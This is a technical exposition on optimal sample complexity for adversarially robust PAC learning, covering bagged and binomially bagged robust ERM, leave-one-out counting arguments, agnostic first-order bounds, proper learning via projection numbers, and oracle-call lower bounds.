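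In the Gaussian model, unlabelled data nearly eliminate the need for extra labels. One labelled example gives a predictor that is right on at least 99% of clean inputs. The learner can use this predictor to label many unlabelled inputs, then average the newly labelled examples as it would average examples with true labels. According to Dan and colleagues, several groups showed in 2019 that, with unlabelled data, robust learning needs no more labels than ordinary learning.

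Attias, Hanneke and Mansour proved a general version in 2022. The number of labels depends on s, the largest number of whole perturbation sets that H can shatter. As Ashtiani and colleagues report the result, order

(s log²(s/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

labelled examples are enough in the realizable setting, together with as many unlabelled ones as a supervised agnostic learner would need labelled ones.

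The learner first treats each h in H as undefined at any x where h is not constant on U(x), and learns from the labelled examples with an existing algorithm for such partial classes. The resulting predictor g is accurate on clean inputs but not necessarily robust. The learner then labels the unlabelled inputs with g and runs an agnostic robust learner on them.

Wrong labels from g do limited damage. Let OPT be the smallest robust risk in H, and suppose that g mislabels a fraction b of clean inputs. On the relabelled data, the best predictor in H has robust risk at most OPT + b. The robust learner adds at most ε/3, and returning to the true labels adds at most b again, for a total of

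OPT + 2b + ε/3.

In the realizable setting, OPT is 0 and the first stage can make b at most ε/3, so the total is at most ε. In the agnostic setting, b can be as large as OPT + ε/3, so the bound on the total becomes 3 × OPT + ε, which is why the agnostic guarantee has a factor of three.

Halfspaces show how much labelling this can save. Suppose inputs have 10,000 features and length at most 1, the halfspaces pass through the origin, and the adversary can move an input by up to 0.1. Then d is 10,000, but s is at most 1/0.1² = 100 however many features there are. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs about 1,000 labelled examples and a million unlabelled ones.

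With tolerance, the partial-class algorithm is unnecessary. Ashtiani and colleagues run robust ERM on every labelling of the unlabelled inputs and keep each predictor that robustly fits its labelling. Sauer's lemma leaves at most about m^s predictors for m unlabelled inputs, where s now refers to the larger perturbation sets. The labelled examples are needed only to choose a good predictor from this list.

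### A cost in one data model and none in the worst case

In the Gaussian model, robustness raises the required number of examples from one to about √p. The 2026 proofs show that when a learner must handle every distribution, robustness raises the number by at most a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri note this difference and call the extra data requirement they rule out a distribution-free cost.

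The two results are compatible because a distribution-free guarantee has to cover the hardest distributions, and the Gaussian model is much easier than these. On the rare-point distributions used to prove the ordinary lower bound, any learner needs order d/ε examples, with or without an adversary. In the Gaussian model, one example is enough for ordinary learning, even though halfspaces in p dimensions have VC dimension p + 1. The adversary can therefore multiply the number of examples needed by √p and still leave it far below p.

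Suppose one family of distributions requires 1 example for ordinary learning and 10 for robust learning, while another requires 100 for either. A learner that must work for both families needs 100 examples whether or not it must be robust, even though robust learning takes ten times as many examples as ordinary learning on the first family.

By 2018, Cullina and colleagues had found that learning halfspaces robustly needs no extra data in the distribution-free setting, and Schmidt and colleagues had found that it needs much more when the data are Gaussian. The distribution-free result for every class of finite VC dimension and every U came only in 2026.

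The Gaussian lower bound applies to every learner, including the optimal learners of 2026. They may still need many more examples to become robust on data that are easy to learn without an adversary. Neural networks often generalise from far fewer examples than their VC dimension would suggest, so they could need more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. The gaps that experimenters measured between ordinary and robust accuracy are consistent with this.

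## Bagging robust minimisers reaches linear sample complexity (August 2026)

In August 2026 Montasser proved the first distribution-free bound that is linear in d and holds for every class and every perturbation set. His learner runs robust ERM on many random resamples of the training data and takes a majority vote. It is much simpler than the boosting learner of 2019 or the graph learner of 2022.

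### The algorithm

Statisticians call this method bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating. Leo Breiman introduced it in 1996, and Kasper Green Larsen proved in 2023 that bagging ordinary ERMs is an optimal way to learn without an adversary. Montasser's version starts with n training examples in a fixed order and repeats three steps N times, where N is of order d* + log(1/δ):

1. Choose a whole number t at random between n/4 and n - 1, and keep only the first t training examples. These form a prefix of the data.
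2. Draw t examples at random from the prefix, with replacement. This is a bootstrap sample.
3. Run robust ERM on the bootstrap sample and store the predictor it returns.

The output is the majority vote of the N stored predictors. With n = 1,000, for instance, one run might use t = 600. The bootstrap sample then contains about 379 different examples, some of them repeated, and leaves out the other 221 or so.

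In the realizable setting, with probability at least 1 - δ over the training data and the resampling, the robust risk of the vote is at most of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / n.

On the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to achieve a robust risk of ε. This matches the rate for ordinary learning, so the learner is optimal over all perturbation sets.

The 2019 bound had d d* in place of d, along with a logarithmic factor. In the earlier example with d = 10, the number of examples required falls from about two million to 1,000. The new bound also has no log k factor, unlike the bound for a single robust ERM with at most k perturbations per input.

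Montasser used ChatGPT Pro and Codex to develop several of the ideas and proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same realizable rate with a different resampling scheme.

### Exchanging the maximum and the average

Let f_S be the predictor that robust ERM returns after training on a set S of n independent examples from D. Let err(S, z, y) be 1 if f_S(z) ≠ y and 0 otherwise. The expected robust risk of a single robust ERM is

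average over (x, y) of [ average over S of [ maximum over z in U(x) of err(S, z, y) ] ].

The 2019 impossibility theorem shows that this can stay above a constant at every sample size. Montasser's proof starts by moving the maximum outside the average over S:

average over (x, y) of [ maximum over z in U(x) of [ average over S of err(S, z, y) ] ].

For every class of VC dimension d and every U, this quantity is at most of order (d/n) log(n/d) in the realizable setting. (Strictly speaking, both maxima are suprema.)

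The two expressions differ only in the order of the maximum and the average over S. When the maximum is inside the average, the adversary picks z after seeing f_S and can target that particular predictor's errors. When the maximum is outside, the adversary must choose one perturbation of x before the training set is drawn, and the average over S is the fraction of training sets whose predictor errs at that perturbation.

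The class behind the impossibility theorem shows how much the two can differ. It has 3n inputs, each predictor is vulnerable on n of them at points it shares with no other predictor, and D is uniform on 2n of the inputs. Suppose that robust ERM always returns a predictor whose n vulnerable inputs all have positive probability under D. Its robust risk is then 1/2 whatever the training set. At any fixed perturbation z, however, at most one predictor errs, and robust ERM can return that predictor only if all n training examples miss its n vulnerable inputs, which has probability 2^(-n). With n = 20, the expected robust risk is 1/2, while the quantity with the maximum outside is less than one in a million.

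A learner with many independent training sets could train a predictor on each and take a majority vote. The vote is wrong at z only if at least half of the predictors err there, and for most examples no perturbation causes that many to err. However, a reliable vote may need order d* predictors. With order d/ε fresh examples for each, the total would be order d d*/ε, which is the 2019 bound without its logarithm. Bootstrap samples avoid needing this many examples by reusing the same ones, and the rest of the proof shows that they work almost as well as fresh data.

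### Fixing the worst perturbation of each input

For each input x, let φ(x) be the perturbation in U(x) on which robust ERM is most likely to err when trained on a random S. If no perturbation attains the maximum error probability, one that nearly attains the supremum is enough. The map φ depends on D, n and the robust ERM rule, but not on the particular training set. The learner does not have to find φ, because it is used only in the proof.

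For a fixed φ, the error set of a predictor h in H is the set of labelled examples (x, y) with h(φ(x)) ≠ y. These error sets have VC dimension at most d, because if they shattered k examples (x_1, y_1), ..., (x_k, y_k), then H would shatter the points φ(x_1), ..., φ(x_k). This holds because y_i and whether h errs on (x_i, y_i) together determine h(φ(x_i)).

The robust loss class has no such limit because each predictor can err at a different perturbation of the same input. In the six-input class, for example, five of the 15 predictors are vulnerable on x_1, but at most one of them errs at φ(x_1).

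On robustly realizable data, robust ERM predicts correctly at every perturbation of its training examples, including φ(x_1), ..., φ(x_n). It therefore acts as an ordinary ERM for the problem in which φ(x) replaces each input x. The classical bound for ERM then gives the order (d/n) log(n/d) stated above.

### Two training runs rarely share a mistake

A sharper result about ordinary ERM removes the logarithm. Let a(x, y) be the probability that f_S errs at φ(x). If we train on two independent sets of n examples, the probability that both predictors err at φ(x) is a(x, y)². Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, proved that the average of this square over random examples is at most

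c d / n

for some constant c.

Their proof groups inputs by how often ERM errs on them. Let R_i be the set of inputs with an error probability between 2^(-i) and 2^(-i+1), and let r be the probability that a random input falls in R_i. About rn training examples land in R_i, so the classical bound limits the average error rate there to order

(d/(rn)) log(rn/d).

By the definition of R_i, this error rate is also at least 2^(-i). Both can hold only if r is at most of order d i 2^i / n. Two runs err together on an input in R_i with probability of order 4^(-i), so R_i contributes at most order

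d i 2^(-i) / n

to the average. These terms add up to order d/n. For the errors of a single run, the factor would be 2^(-i) instead of 4^(-i), and the terms would not shrink as i grows.

In ordinary learning, this is almost enough to bound the error of a majority vote. If we split the data into thirds, run ERM on each and take a majority vote, the vote errs at x only if at least two of the three predictors do. There are three pairs, so the expected error is of order d/n. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proved that this vote also has the optimal error rate with probability at least 1 - δ.

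Three robust ERMs are not enough against an adversary, who can search all of U(x) after training for a mistake they share. Suppose we change the class above so that any two predictors vulnerable on the same input share one bad perturbation of it. At most two predictors give any point -1, and shattering three points would require four that do so for each point, so the VC dimension is 2. If robust ERM spreads its choices evenly over the inputs, each run is vulnerable on a given input with probability 1/2. At least two of three runs are then vulnerable on it with probability 1/2, and the adversary can use their shared bad perturbation. So the vote of three has an expected robust risk of 1/2 at every n.

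A vote of any five different predictors would be right everywhere in this example, but in classes with a larger d*, larger groups of predictors can share mistakes. Montasser proved that some classes require d* runs of robust ERM, no matter how much data there is.

### Counting leave-one-out errors

We next transfer the two-run bound to bootstrap samples. For any robustly realizable dataset T of n examples, we hold out example i and consider the vote over all possible bootstrap samples of n - 1 draws from the rest. There are (n - 1)^(n-1) such samples, so we could compute the full vote only for tiny datasets, but it is convenient for the proof. We want to show that the vote makes a robust error on the held-out example for at most order d of the n choices of i.

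Apply the two-run bound to the uniform distribution on T itself, with training sets of n - 1 draws. Such a training set misses example i with probability

(1 - 1/n)^(n-1) ≥ 1/e,

or at least 37%. If the training set contains example i, robust ERM is right on all of U(x_i). If it misses example i, it is a bootstrap sample of the other n - 1 examples. So for every z in U(x_i), the probability of an error at z after drawing from T is at least 1/e times the probability of an error at z after drawing from T without example i.

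Now suppose that the full vote with example i held out errs at some z in U(x_i). At least half of its predictors must err there, so the probability of an error at z after drawing from T is at least 1/(2e). Therefore

a(x_i, y_i)² ≥ 1/(4e²).

By the two-run bound, these squares average at most cd/(n - 1) over T, so their sum is at most 2cd. At most 8e²cd examples therefore have a square of at least 1/(4e²). It follows that the full vote makes at most Cd leave-one-out errors, with C = 8e²c, for every U and for robustly realizable datasets of any size. By the leave-one-out argument, the vote's expected robust risk after n - 1 examples is at most Cd/n.

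The proofs do not optimise the constants. In Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's explicit version, the two-run bound is 62,400(d + 1)/n, which would make C several million. The theorem shows how the required sample size grows with d, but its constants are too large to be useful for choosing a sample size in practice.

### The third conjecture of 2022

The third conjecture of 2022, that dim(H, U) is at most of order d, follows from the bound of Cd on leave-one-out errors. If every edge of the global one-inclusion graph is oriented by the full vote's answer, an edge can point away from a dataset only when the vote errs on a held-out example, so no adversarial out-degree exceeds Cd.

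The graph learner uses an orientation with the smallest possible maximum out-degree, so its expected robust risk after n - 1 examples is also at most Cd/n for every U, and it is within a constant factor of the best possible for each pair.

### Averaging over prefixes

The bound so far is on expected risk. Montasser uses the 2023 method of combining predictors trained on prefixes of many lengths to get a bound that holds with probability at least 1 - δ and depends on δ only through log(1/δ). Let B_t be the full vote over bootstrap samples of the first t examples, for t from n/4 to n - 1.

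Example t + 1 was not used to train B_t, so it is a fair test of B_t's robust risk. With high probability, the sum of the robust risks over all t is at most a constant times the number of failed tests, plus a term of order log(1/δ).

To bound the number of failed tests, suppose we know which t + 1 examples came first but not their order. Each is equally likely to have come last, and B_t would fail on at most Cd of them, so the test fails with probability at most Cd/(t + 1). Adding these probabilities gives at most

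Cd × (1/(n/4 + 1) + ... + 1/n) ≤ Cd ln 4.

With high probability, the actual number of failures is at most a constant times this, plus another term of order log(1/δ). Dividing by the number of prefixes, 3n/4, gives an average robust risk of order (d + log(1/δ))/n.

### Thinning the vote

The learner cannot compute any B_t, so it approximates each one with a small random vote, which might not preserve a narrow majority. Montasser therefore uses a stricter test, under which an example fails if at most 7/8 of the predictors in B_t are right at some perturbation of it. This makes the bound on leave-one-out errors 16 times larger, but still of order d.

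The next step is to pool the predictors from all the prefixes, giving each prefix equal weight. If at most 3/4 of the pool is right at some perturbation z, then at least 1/7 of the prefixes have at most 7/8 of their predictors right at z. Otherwise, more than 6/7 of the prefixes would have more than 7/8 right, and more than 6/7 × 7/8 = 3/4 of the pool would be right. The probability that a random example has such a perturbation is therefore at most seven times the average failure rate over prefixes, which is still of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. For every other example, more than 3/4 of the pool is right at every perturbation.

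Each round of the algorithm draws one predictor at random from this pool. By the same uniform convergence argument as in the 2019 thinning step, order d* + log(1/δ) draws are enough for the share of correct predictors to be within 1/8 of the pool's share at all inputs at once. On these other examples, more than

3/4 - 1/8 = 5/8

of the drawn predictors are right at every perturbation, so their majority vote makes no robust error.

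Both proofs reduce a large vote to order d* predictors, but this affected the sample complexity only in the 2019 compression argument. In the new proof, the pool already has low robust risk before this reduction, and drawing more predictors from it takes more computation but no more data.

For the agnostic setting, Montasser inserts this learner into the 2019 reduction. The number of examples it needs for a robust risk of 1/3 is now of order d, so the excess robust risk is at most of order

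√((d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n).

Hanneke and Shaeiri removed the logarithmic factor a month later.

### Why the lower bound for local learners does not apply

Bagged robust ERM is a local learner that succeeds for every perturbation set U, but by the 2022 theorem every local learner fails for some perturbation set. The two results are compatible because the class in that theorem, built from infinitely many pairs of inputs, has infinite VC dimension, so the bound Cd/n does not apply to it.

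To see what changes when d is finite, keep only the first d pairs of inputs, and let the distribution be uniform on these 2d inputs. In each pair, the adversary can move one of the two inputs to the middle point. If this movable input is in the training set, at least 63% of full-size bootstrap samples contain it. Robust ERM labels the middle point correctly on each of those, so the majority is right. If the movable input is missing from the training set, the data do not determine the correct label, and the vote may be wrong. The expected robust risk of a full vote, without the prefix step, is therefore at most

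(1/2) × (1 - 1/(2d))^n,

which is about (1/2)e^(-n/(2d)). With d = 300, this is 42% after 100 examples and 0.3% after 3,000. When there are infinitely many pairs, the distribution can always spread over so many of them that n examples miss most of the movable inputs.

Montasser and colleagues took the 2022 theorem as evidence that learners should use the structure of U at test time. But for classes of finite VC dimension, a learner that sees perturbations only of its training examples can match, up to constants, the best guarantee that holds for every U, even if U varies irregularly from one input to the next. Adversarial training is also local in this sense. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that it can fail at every sample size, but for these classes the failure comes from choosing a single predictor in H rather than from locality.

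Knowing U everywhere can still be essential when d is infinite, as in the full 2022 construction. When d is finite, it helps by reducing the sample size needed for a particular H and U. In the example with 300 pairs of inputs, a learner with that knowledge needs no data.

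## Binomial bagging and the optimal agnostic rate (September 2026)

In September 2026 Hanneke and Shaeiri published a second proof that robust learning needs only order d/ε examples in the realizable setting. They had reached this result independently, before Montasser's preprint became public. They resample the data differently from Montasser, and their argument is much shorter. They also remove the logarithms from the agnostic bound. They report that the main ideas came from a long exchange with two AI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

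### Voting over every subset

The learner keeps each training example independently with probability 1/2, then runs robust ERM on the examples it kept. The idealised version runs robust ERM on each of the 2^n subsets of the training set and takes the majority vote of the resulting predictors. For the empty subset, robust ERM returns some fixed member of H. Hanneke and Shaeiri call the method binomial bagging because the size of a random subset follows a binomial distribution.

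A full-size bootstrap sample repeats some examples and leaves out about 37% of them, while a binomial subset has no repeats and leaves out about half. The coin flips are also independent, which makes the subsets easy to count. Exactly half of them omit a given example, and exactly 2^(n-r) omit r given examples. The proof needs little more than these two facts. Running robust ERM on all 2^n subsets is infeasible, but a modest number of random subsets is enough, by the same thinning argument as for bootstrap samples.

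### At most 60d leave-one-out errors

Suppose each example in any robustly realizable dataset of n examples is held out in turn, and the full vote over subsets of the others labels its perturbations. Let q be the number of held-out examples on which the vote makes a robust error. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q is at most 60d for every U and n.

Call these q examples hard. For each hard example (x_i, y_i), fix one perturbation z_i in U(x_i) that the vote mislabels when example i is held out. The rest of the proof uses only these q points, so the perturbation sets can be infinite.

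Half of all 2^n subsets omit example i, and the predictors trained on these subsets are exactly the ones that vote when example i is held out. Since the vote is wrong at z_i, at least half of these predictors are wrong there, which is at least a quarter of all 2^n predictors. This holds for every hard example, so the average predictor errs on at least q/4 of the q hard examples.

Such a high average is possible only if many predictors make many errors. Let g be the fraction of predictors that err at q/5 points or more. Each of these errs at no more than q points, and each of the others errs at fewer than q/5, so

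q/4 ≤ g × q + (1 - g) × q/5.

This gives g ≥ 1/16. At least 2^n/16 subsets therefore lead to predictors with q/5 errors or more.

A predictor that errs at z_i cannot have trained on example i, because robust ERM is correct on all of U(x_i) for every example it trains on. If a predictor errs at r of the points, its subset must have omitted all r of those examples, and only 2^(n-r) subsets do. With n = 20 and r = 10, at most 1,024 of the 1,048,576 subsets can produce a particular pattern of ten errors.

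There are also few patterns to share out. Since the labels y_i are fixed, the error pattern of a predictor determines how it labels the q points, and the reverse is also true. Sauer's lemma therefore allows at most (eq/d)^d patterns if q ≥ d ≥ 1. Divide the 2^n/16 subsets among these patterns, and some pattern with at least q/5 errors must come from at least

2^n / (16 (eq/d)^d)

subsets. But it can come from at most 2^(n - q/5) subsets. Comparing the two counts gives

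2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially with q, while the right side grows only like a power of q. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 2^12 = 4,096 and the right side is 16 × 60e, or about 2,610, so the inequality fails there and for every larger q. For general d and q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 × 163^d, so the gap widens as d grows. Hence q is at most 60d.

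The leave-one-out argument bounds the expected robust risk after n - 1 examples by 60d/n. When d = 10, just under 60,000 examples guarantee an expected robust risk of 1%. The explicit version of Montasser's proof has a constant of several million in place of 60. Combining votes from prefixes of the data, as before, gives the realizable rate of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. When d = 10, the constants of the 2023 prefix method imply that about 584,000 examples guarantee a robust risk of 1% with probability 99%.

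Hanneke and Shaeiri also sketch an information-theoretic proof. Each error shows that the learner omitted the corresponding example, so the error pattern carries information about the coin flips. It carries at least 0.31 bits about the coin of each hard example, or 0.31q bits in total. But a pattern chosen from at most (eq/d)^d possibilities cannot carry more than d log2(eq/d) bits. Hanneke and Shaeiri don't give a constant for this version, but the lower bound already exceeds the upper bound at q = 19d, which is a contradiction.

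### The bound when no predictor is perfect

In the agnostic setting, let R* be the smallest robust risk of any predictor in H. The main theorem gives a learner whose robust risk, with probability at least 1 - δ, is at most

R* + C × [ √(R* (d + log(1/δ)) / n) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n ],

for every U and every distribution, where C is a fixed constant. Learning theorists call this a first-order bound because the excess over R* shrinks when R* itself is small. The reason is that the best predictor makes about R*n robust errors on n examples, and this number fluctuates by only about √(R*n). When errors are rare, there is less noise in comparing predictors.

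In the realizable setting R* is 0, so the square root vanishes and order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. In general R* is at most 1, so the square root is at most √((d + log(1/δ))/n), and order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples bring the robust risk to within ε of R*. For d = 50, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, and ignoring constants, these are the same 5,700 and 569,000 examples as in ordinary learning. The first-order bound also covers the cases in between. If the best predictor has a robust risk of 4%, the square root asks for only about 23,000 examples. Montasser's agnostic bound, which contains d log² n in place of d, would require about 180 million examples whatever R* is.

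No learner can improve on these rates for all perturbation sets at once, because one of those sets is U(x) = {x}, where the lower bounds for ordinary learning apply. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) lists both ordinary rates as optimal, scaling as 1/ε in the realizable setting and 1/ε² in the agnostic one. For values of R* in between, *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) derives a matching lower bound from older work by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi: for every learner, there are a class of VC dimension d and a distribution on which, with probability at least δ, the excess is at least a constant times the two terms in the first-order bound. Binomial bagging is therefore optimal over all perturbation sets in both settings.

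When U(x) = {x}, the theorem also covers ordinary learning, where it implies that voting over ERMs trained on random subsets is optimal. Larsen had already proved this for bootstrap samples in the realizable setting in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*. In August 2026, Mathiasen and colleagues reached the first-order agnostic bound for ordinary learning by orienting a graph of all possible labellings. Hanneke and Shaeiri replace the graph with binomial bagging and keep the final step of that proof, which chooses a threshold.

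### Why one half is the wrong threshold

Let the score of an input z be the fraction of predictors that output +1 on z. A majority vote outputs +1 when the score is at least 1/2. As with votes over prefixes, its robust risk can be up to twice the average share of wrong predictors. In the realizable setting that share tends to zero, so twice the share does too. In the agnostic setting the share may stay near R*, so the vote's risk may stay near 2R* however much data there is.

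Suppose R* is 10%. On 80% of examples, all predictors are right at every perturbation. Another 10% of examples are positive, and each has a perturbation with a score of 0.49. The last 10% are negative, and each has a perturbation with a score of 0.51. The majority vote makes a robust error on every example in the last two groups, so its robust risk is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 corrects the errors on the positive examples, and raising it to 0.6 corrects those on the negative ones. Either change reduces the robust risk to 10%.

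The agnostic learner therefore chooses its threshold from data, without needing the values of d or R*. It averages scores computed from prefixes that contain between one third and two thirds of the training examples. It then tries different thresholds on the unused last third of the data and picks one with the fewest robust errors.

This last step is easy even if U(x) is infinite. A positive example is robustly correct if the lowest score in U(x) reaches the threshold, and a negative one is robustly correct if the highest score in U(x) stays below it. Each held-out example thus reduces to one number and a label, and the learner only has to place a threshold on a line, a problem of VC dimension 1. By a lemma of Mathiasen and colleagues, choosing the threshold this way adds at most order

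√(Q log(1/δ) / n) + log(1/δ) / n

to the risk Q of the best threshold. The constant in their lemma is 223,000, so this bound is no guide to actual sample sizes either.

Some threshold always has a robust risk no higher than the average share of predictors that are wrong at the worst perturbation. Suppose the threshold is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the lowest score around a positive example is 0.7, the threshold lands above it with probability 0.3, which is the share of predictors that are wrong at that perturbation. The same argument applies to negative examples. The expected robust risk of a random threshold therefore equals the average share, and the best threshold does at least as well.

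### The truncated loss

The remaining step is to bound these shares. For a dataset of n examples, consider the predictors trained without example i, and let s_i be the largest share of them that err at any single perturbation of x_i. Let r be the fewest robust errors that any predictor in H makes on the whole dataset.

In the realizable proof, a predictor never errs on an example it kept. Now it may, but not often. Draw a random subset and run robust ERM on it. On the examples it kept, the resulting predictor makes no more robust errors than the best predictor for the whole dataset makes there, which is r/2 on average. On the omitted examples, it errs at the worst perturbations (s_1 + ... + s_n)/2 times on average. So the sum of the shares can exceed r only if predictors do worse on omitted examples than on kept ones. Coin flips decide which examples are which, and for a class of VC dimension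 d a standard bound limits the average difference to order √(dn). This gives

s_1 + ... + s_n ≤ r + c√(dn)

for some constant c. After division by n, the excess is of order √(d/n). That is good enough when R* is large, but in the realizable setting it is far above the correct d/n.

The bound is loose because it has to allow for many tiny shares. If 10,000 examples each have a share of 0.03, the shares add up to 300, although a sensible threshold would get all of the examples right. The truncated loss ignores such examples. It subtracts a small number α from each share and replaces negative results with zero. With α = 0.05, a share of 0.03 counts as 0 and a share of 0.3 counts as 0.25.

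Suppose that m examples have shares above α. The argument above works for these m examples alone, and the subtraction now takes αm off their total. The sum of the truncated losses is therefore at most

r + c√(dm) - αm ≤ r + c²d/(4α).

The inequality holds because αm eventually outgrows √(dm), so √(dm) − αm has a maximum that does not depend on n. With d = 10 and α = 0.05, d/α is 200 at every sample size, while √(dn) rises from 316 to 3,162 as n goes from 10,000 to a million.

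Truncation has a price when the learner chooses its threshold. An example with a share of at most α is safe only if the threshold stays between α and 1 - α, so the random threshold has to come from this shorter range. Its average risk is then at most the average truncated loss divided by 1 - 2α. Once prefix averaging has carried the leave-one-out bound over to new examples, the learner's robust risk is at most

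R* + C × [ αR* + (d + log(1/δ)) / (αn) ].

As α grows, the first term in the brackets increases and the second decreases. They are equal when α is √((d + log(1/δ))/(R*n)), and each is then the size of the square root in the main theorem. When R* is so low that this α is not small, a constant α gives the remaining term, (d + log(1/δ))/n. The learner never uses α, so the same procedure reaches the right rate for every R*.

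### Proper learners and the projection number

A vote or a thresholded score need not belong to H. For many classes, namely those with a finite projection number, a member of H can replace the vote without losing the guarantee. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) introduced the projection number for ordinary learning in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*.

The projection number of H is the smallest whole number k ≥ 2 such that, for every finite collection of predictors from H, possibly with repeats, some predictor in H agrees with the majority vote on every input where fewer than 1/k of the collection's predictors disagree with the majority.

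For thresholds on the line, k = 2, because the majority vote of several thresholds is the median threshold. Intervals need k = 3 (if the class includes the empty interval). In the earlier example, the vote of [0, 2], [1, 4] and [3, 5] is not an interval, but one of the three disagrees with the other two at every point of [0, 5]. With k = 3, an interval therefore has to match the vote only outside [0, 5], and any interval inside [0, 5] does. Bousquet and colleagues show that halfspaces over m features have a projection number of m + 2, which is d + 1.

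The class that Montasser and colleagues used to rule out proper learning has an infinite projection number. In its six-input version, at most one of the 15 predictors differs from the vote at each point, but none outputs +1 everywhere, as the vote does. So k is at least 15. The version with 3n inputs raises this bound to C(3n, n), and the full class contains all these versions.

When k is finite, the proper learner runs robust ERM on every subset as before, then outputs a member of H that agrees with the majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of the predictors dissent. If this output errs at a perturbation z_i of a held-out example, then at least 1/k of the predictors trained without that example also err at z_i. Otherwise, the majority would be correct at z_i with fewer than 1/k dissenting, and the output would have to agree with it. The counting proof still works with 1/k in place of one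 half and bounds the number of leave-one-out errors by order k d log k.

The learner cannot take a vote over prefixes, because that might lead out of H again. But at least half of the proper predictors from different prefixes have at most twice the average robust risk. If the learner draws order log(1/δ) of them at random, it will very probably include a good one, and it can pick the best of the draw on held-out data. In the realizable setting, it needs order

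(k d log k + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples, for every perturbation set U. The 2020 bound for ordinary proper learning was of order k²(d log k + log(1/δ))/ε, so the new one is better even without an adversary. For halfspaces over 10 features, d = 11 and k = 12. With ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and the δ term, the new bound is about 33,000 examples and the old one about 394,000, while an improper learner needs about 1,100.

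With an adversary, one proper learner can succeed where another fails at every sample size, even for halfplanes. In one example, infinitely many inputs x_1, x_2, ... lie near the centre of a circle, all with label +1. Each finite set B of these inputs has its own point on the circle, and the points are spaced so that a straight line can separate any one of them from the other points and all the inputs. The adversary can move x_i to the point for B whenever B contains x_i. The halfplane that labels only the point for B as −1 therefore makes robust errors on exactly the inputs in B. If the distribution is uniform on the first 2n inputs, robust ERM may respond to n examples with the halfplane that errs on every unseen input, so its robust risk can be at least 1/2 at every n. Halfplanes have a projection number of 4, so the projected vote learns them properly for any U, including this one.

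A finite projection number is sufficient for proper robust learning but not necessary for every U, as the case U(x) = {x} shows. The number is also sensitive to small changes in H. Bousquet and colleagues consider the class of predictors that output +1 at exactly one whole number and -1 at all others. The vote of any three different predictors is -1 everywhere, which no predictor in the class matches, and larger collections show that the projection number is infinite. Adding the constant predictor -1 to the class reduces the number to 2.

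## What the optimal learners cost to run, and what has been tried on neural networks

Both 2026 learners use robust ERM as a black box, so their running time depends on how many times they call it and how long each call takes. The theorems bound only the number of calls.

### Counting the calls

The 2019 learner makes about n^d calls, while bagging makes on the order of d* + log(1/δ). In the earlier example with d = 10 and d* = 2,047, the number of calls falls from more than 10^56 to a few thousand, ignoring constants. The number of steps between calls also falls, from about n^(d d*) to about d* n.

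| Learner | Oracle calls, up to constants | What can run in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting (2019) | n^d | the calls, but not the boosting rounds |
| Bagging, realizable | d* + log(1/δ) | everything |
| Binomial bagging, realizable | n (d* + log(n/δ)) | everything |
| Bagging, agnostic | d* (log n + log(1/δ)) | the calls within each boosting round |

Binomial bagging has the extra factor of n because Hanneke and Shaeiri approximate the vote for each prefix of the data separately. Montasser draws a new random prefix for every call, which avoids this factor.

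With enough computers, either bagging method could make all its calls at once, since no resample depends on the result of another. Boosting rounds have to run in sequence, and Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a 2024 result by Karbasi and Larsen that substantially reducing the number of rounds can require exponentially more calls. Montasser's agnostic learner boosts bagged votes, so it still has to run order log n rounds in sequence.

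### Why some classes need d* calls

A few thousand calls is still a lot for a class with d = 10, and d* can double each time d increases by one. Montasser proved that learners restricted to oracle calls cannot avoid this growth in general. For every d and every sample size, he constructed a family of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) - 1. Any learner that makes at most d* - 1 calls has robust risk above 1/5, with probability at least 1/3, on some class in the family. This holds even if the learner chooses each call based on the results of earlier ones and combines the returned predictors in any way. The learner's design can depend on the family, but the learner is not told which class in it is being used.

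The case d = 1, with d* = 3, shows how the proof works. At every point the adversary can use, all predictors in the class, with at most one exception, output the same label, called the point's main label. Each predictor is the only one to output -1 at some point with main label +1, and the only one to output +1 at some point with main label -1. Any three predictors therefore produce all eight patterns of labels, but no point splits four predictors two against two.

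The adversary can move a positive example only to points with main label +1, and a negative one only to points with main label -1. The learner therefore has to work out the main labels. The points come in many blocks, each shuffled independently, so training examples from one block give no information about the main labels in another.

Suppose the learner has made two calls and received h_1 and h_2. In a block it has not seen, let u be the point with main label +1 where only h_1 dissents, and v the point with main label -1 where only h_2 dissents:

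- h_1 outputs -1 at both u and v
- h_2 outputs +1 at both u and v
- every other predictor outputs +1 at u and -1 at v

The two returned predictors do not distinguish u from v, although u and v have opposite correct labels, so the learner can only guess which is positive. The adversary moves a test example from this block to u or v according to its label. If the two labels are equally likely, the learner is wrong half the time.

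A third predictor would solve the problem. At any point, at most one of three different predictors differs from the main label, so their majority vote is always the main label. For general d, up to 2^d - 1 predictors can differ from the main label at a point. If the learner has only d* - 1 = 2(2^d - 1) predictors, half of them can differ from it at u and the other half at v. With d* different predictors, fewer than half can differ from it at any point.

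The learner would also succeed if a call returned the one predictor with zero robust risk. To make this unlikely, Montasser used a class so large that about 1,000 d* other predictors also fit the training data. For d = 1 and ten training examples, the class must contain about 2 × 10^38 predictors. All but the perfect one have a robust risk above 99.9%, but any three of them together make no robust errors.

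The oracle's choice of predictors could reveal the order of the points, but the learner gets almost no information about a typical block this way. Two choices among 2 × 10^38 predictors carry at most about 254 bits, and the construction has about 88 million blocks.

Rawal and Zhivotovskiy showed that three calls are enough for ordinary learning, whatever d* is. Robust learning therefore needs more calls in the worst case, even though it needs the same number of examples up to constants.

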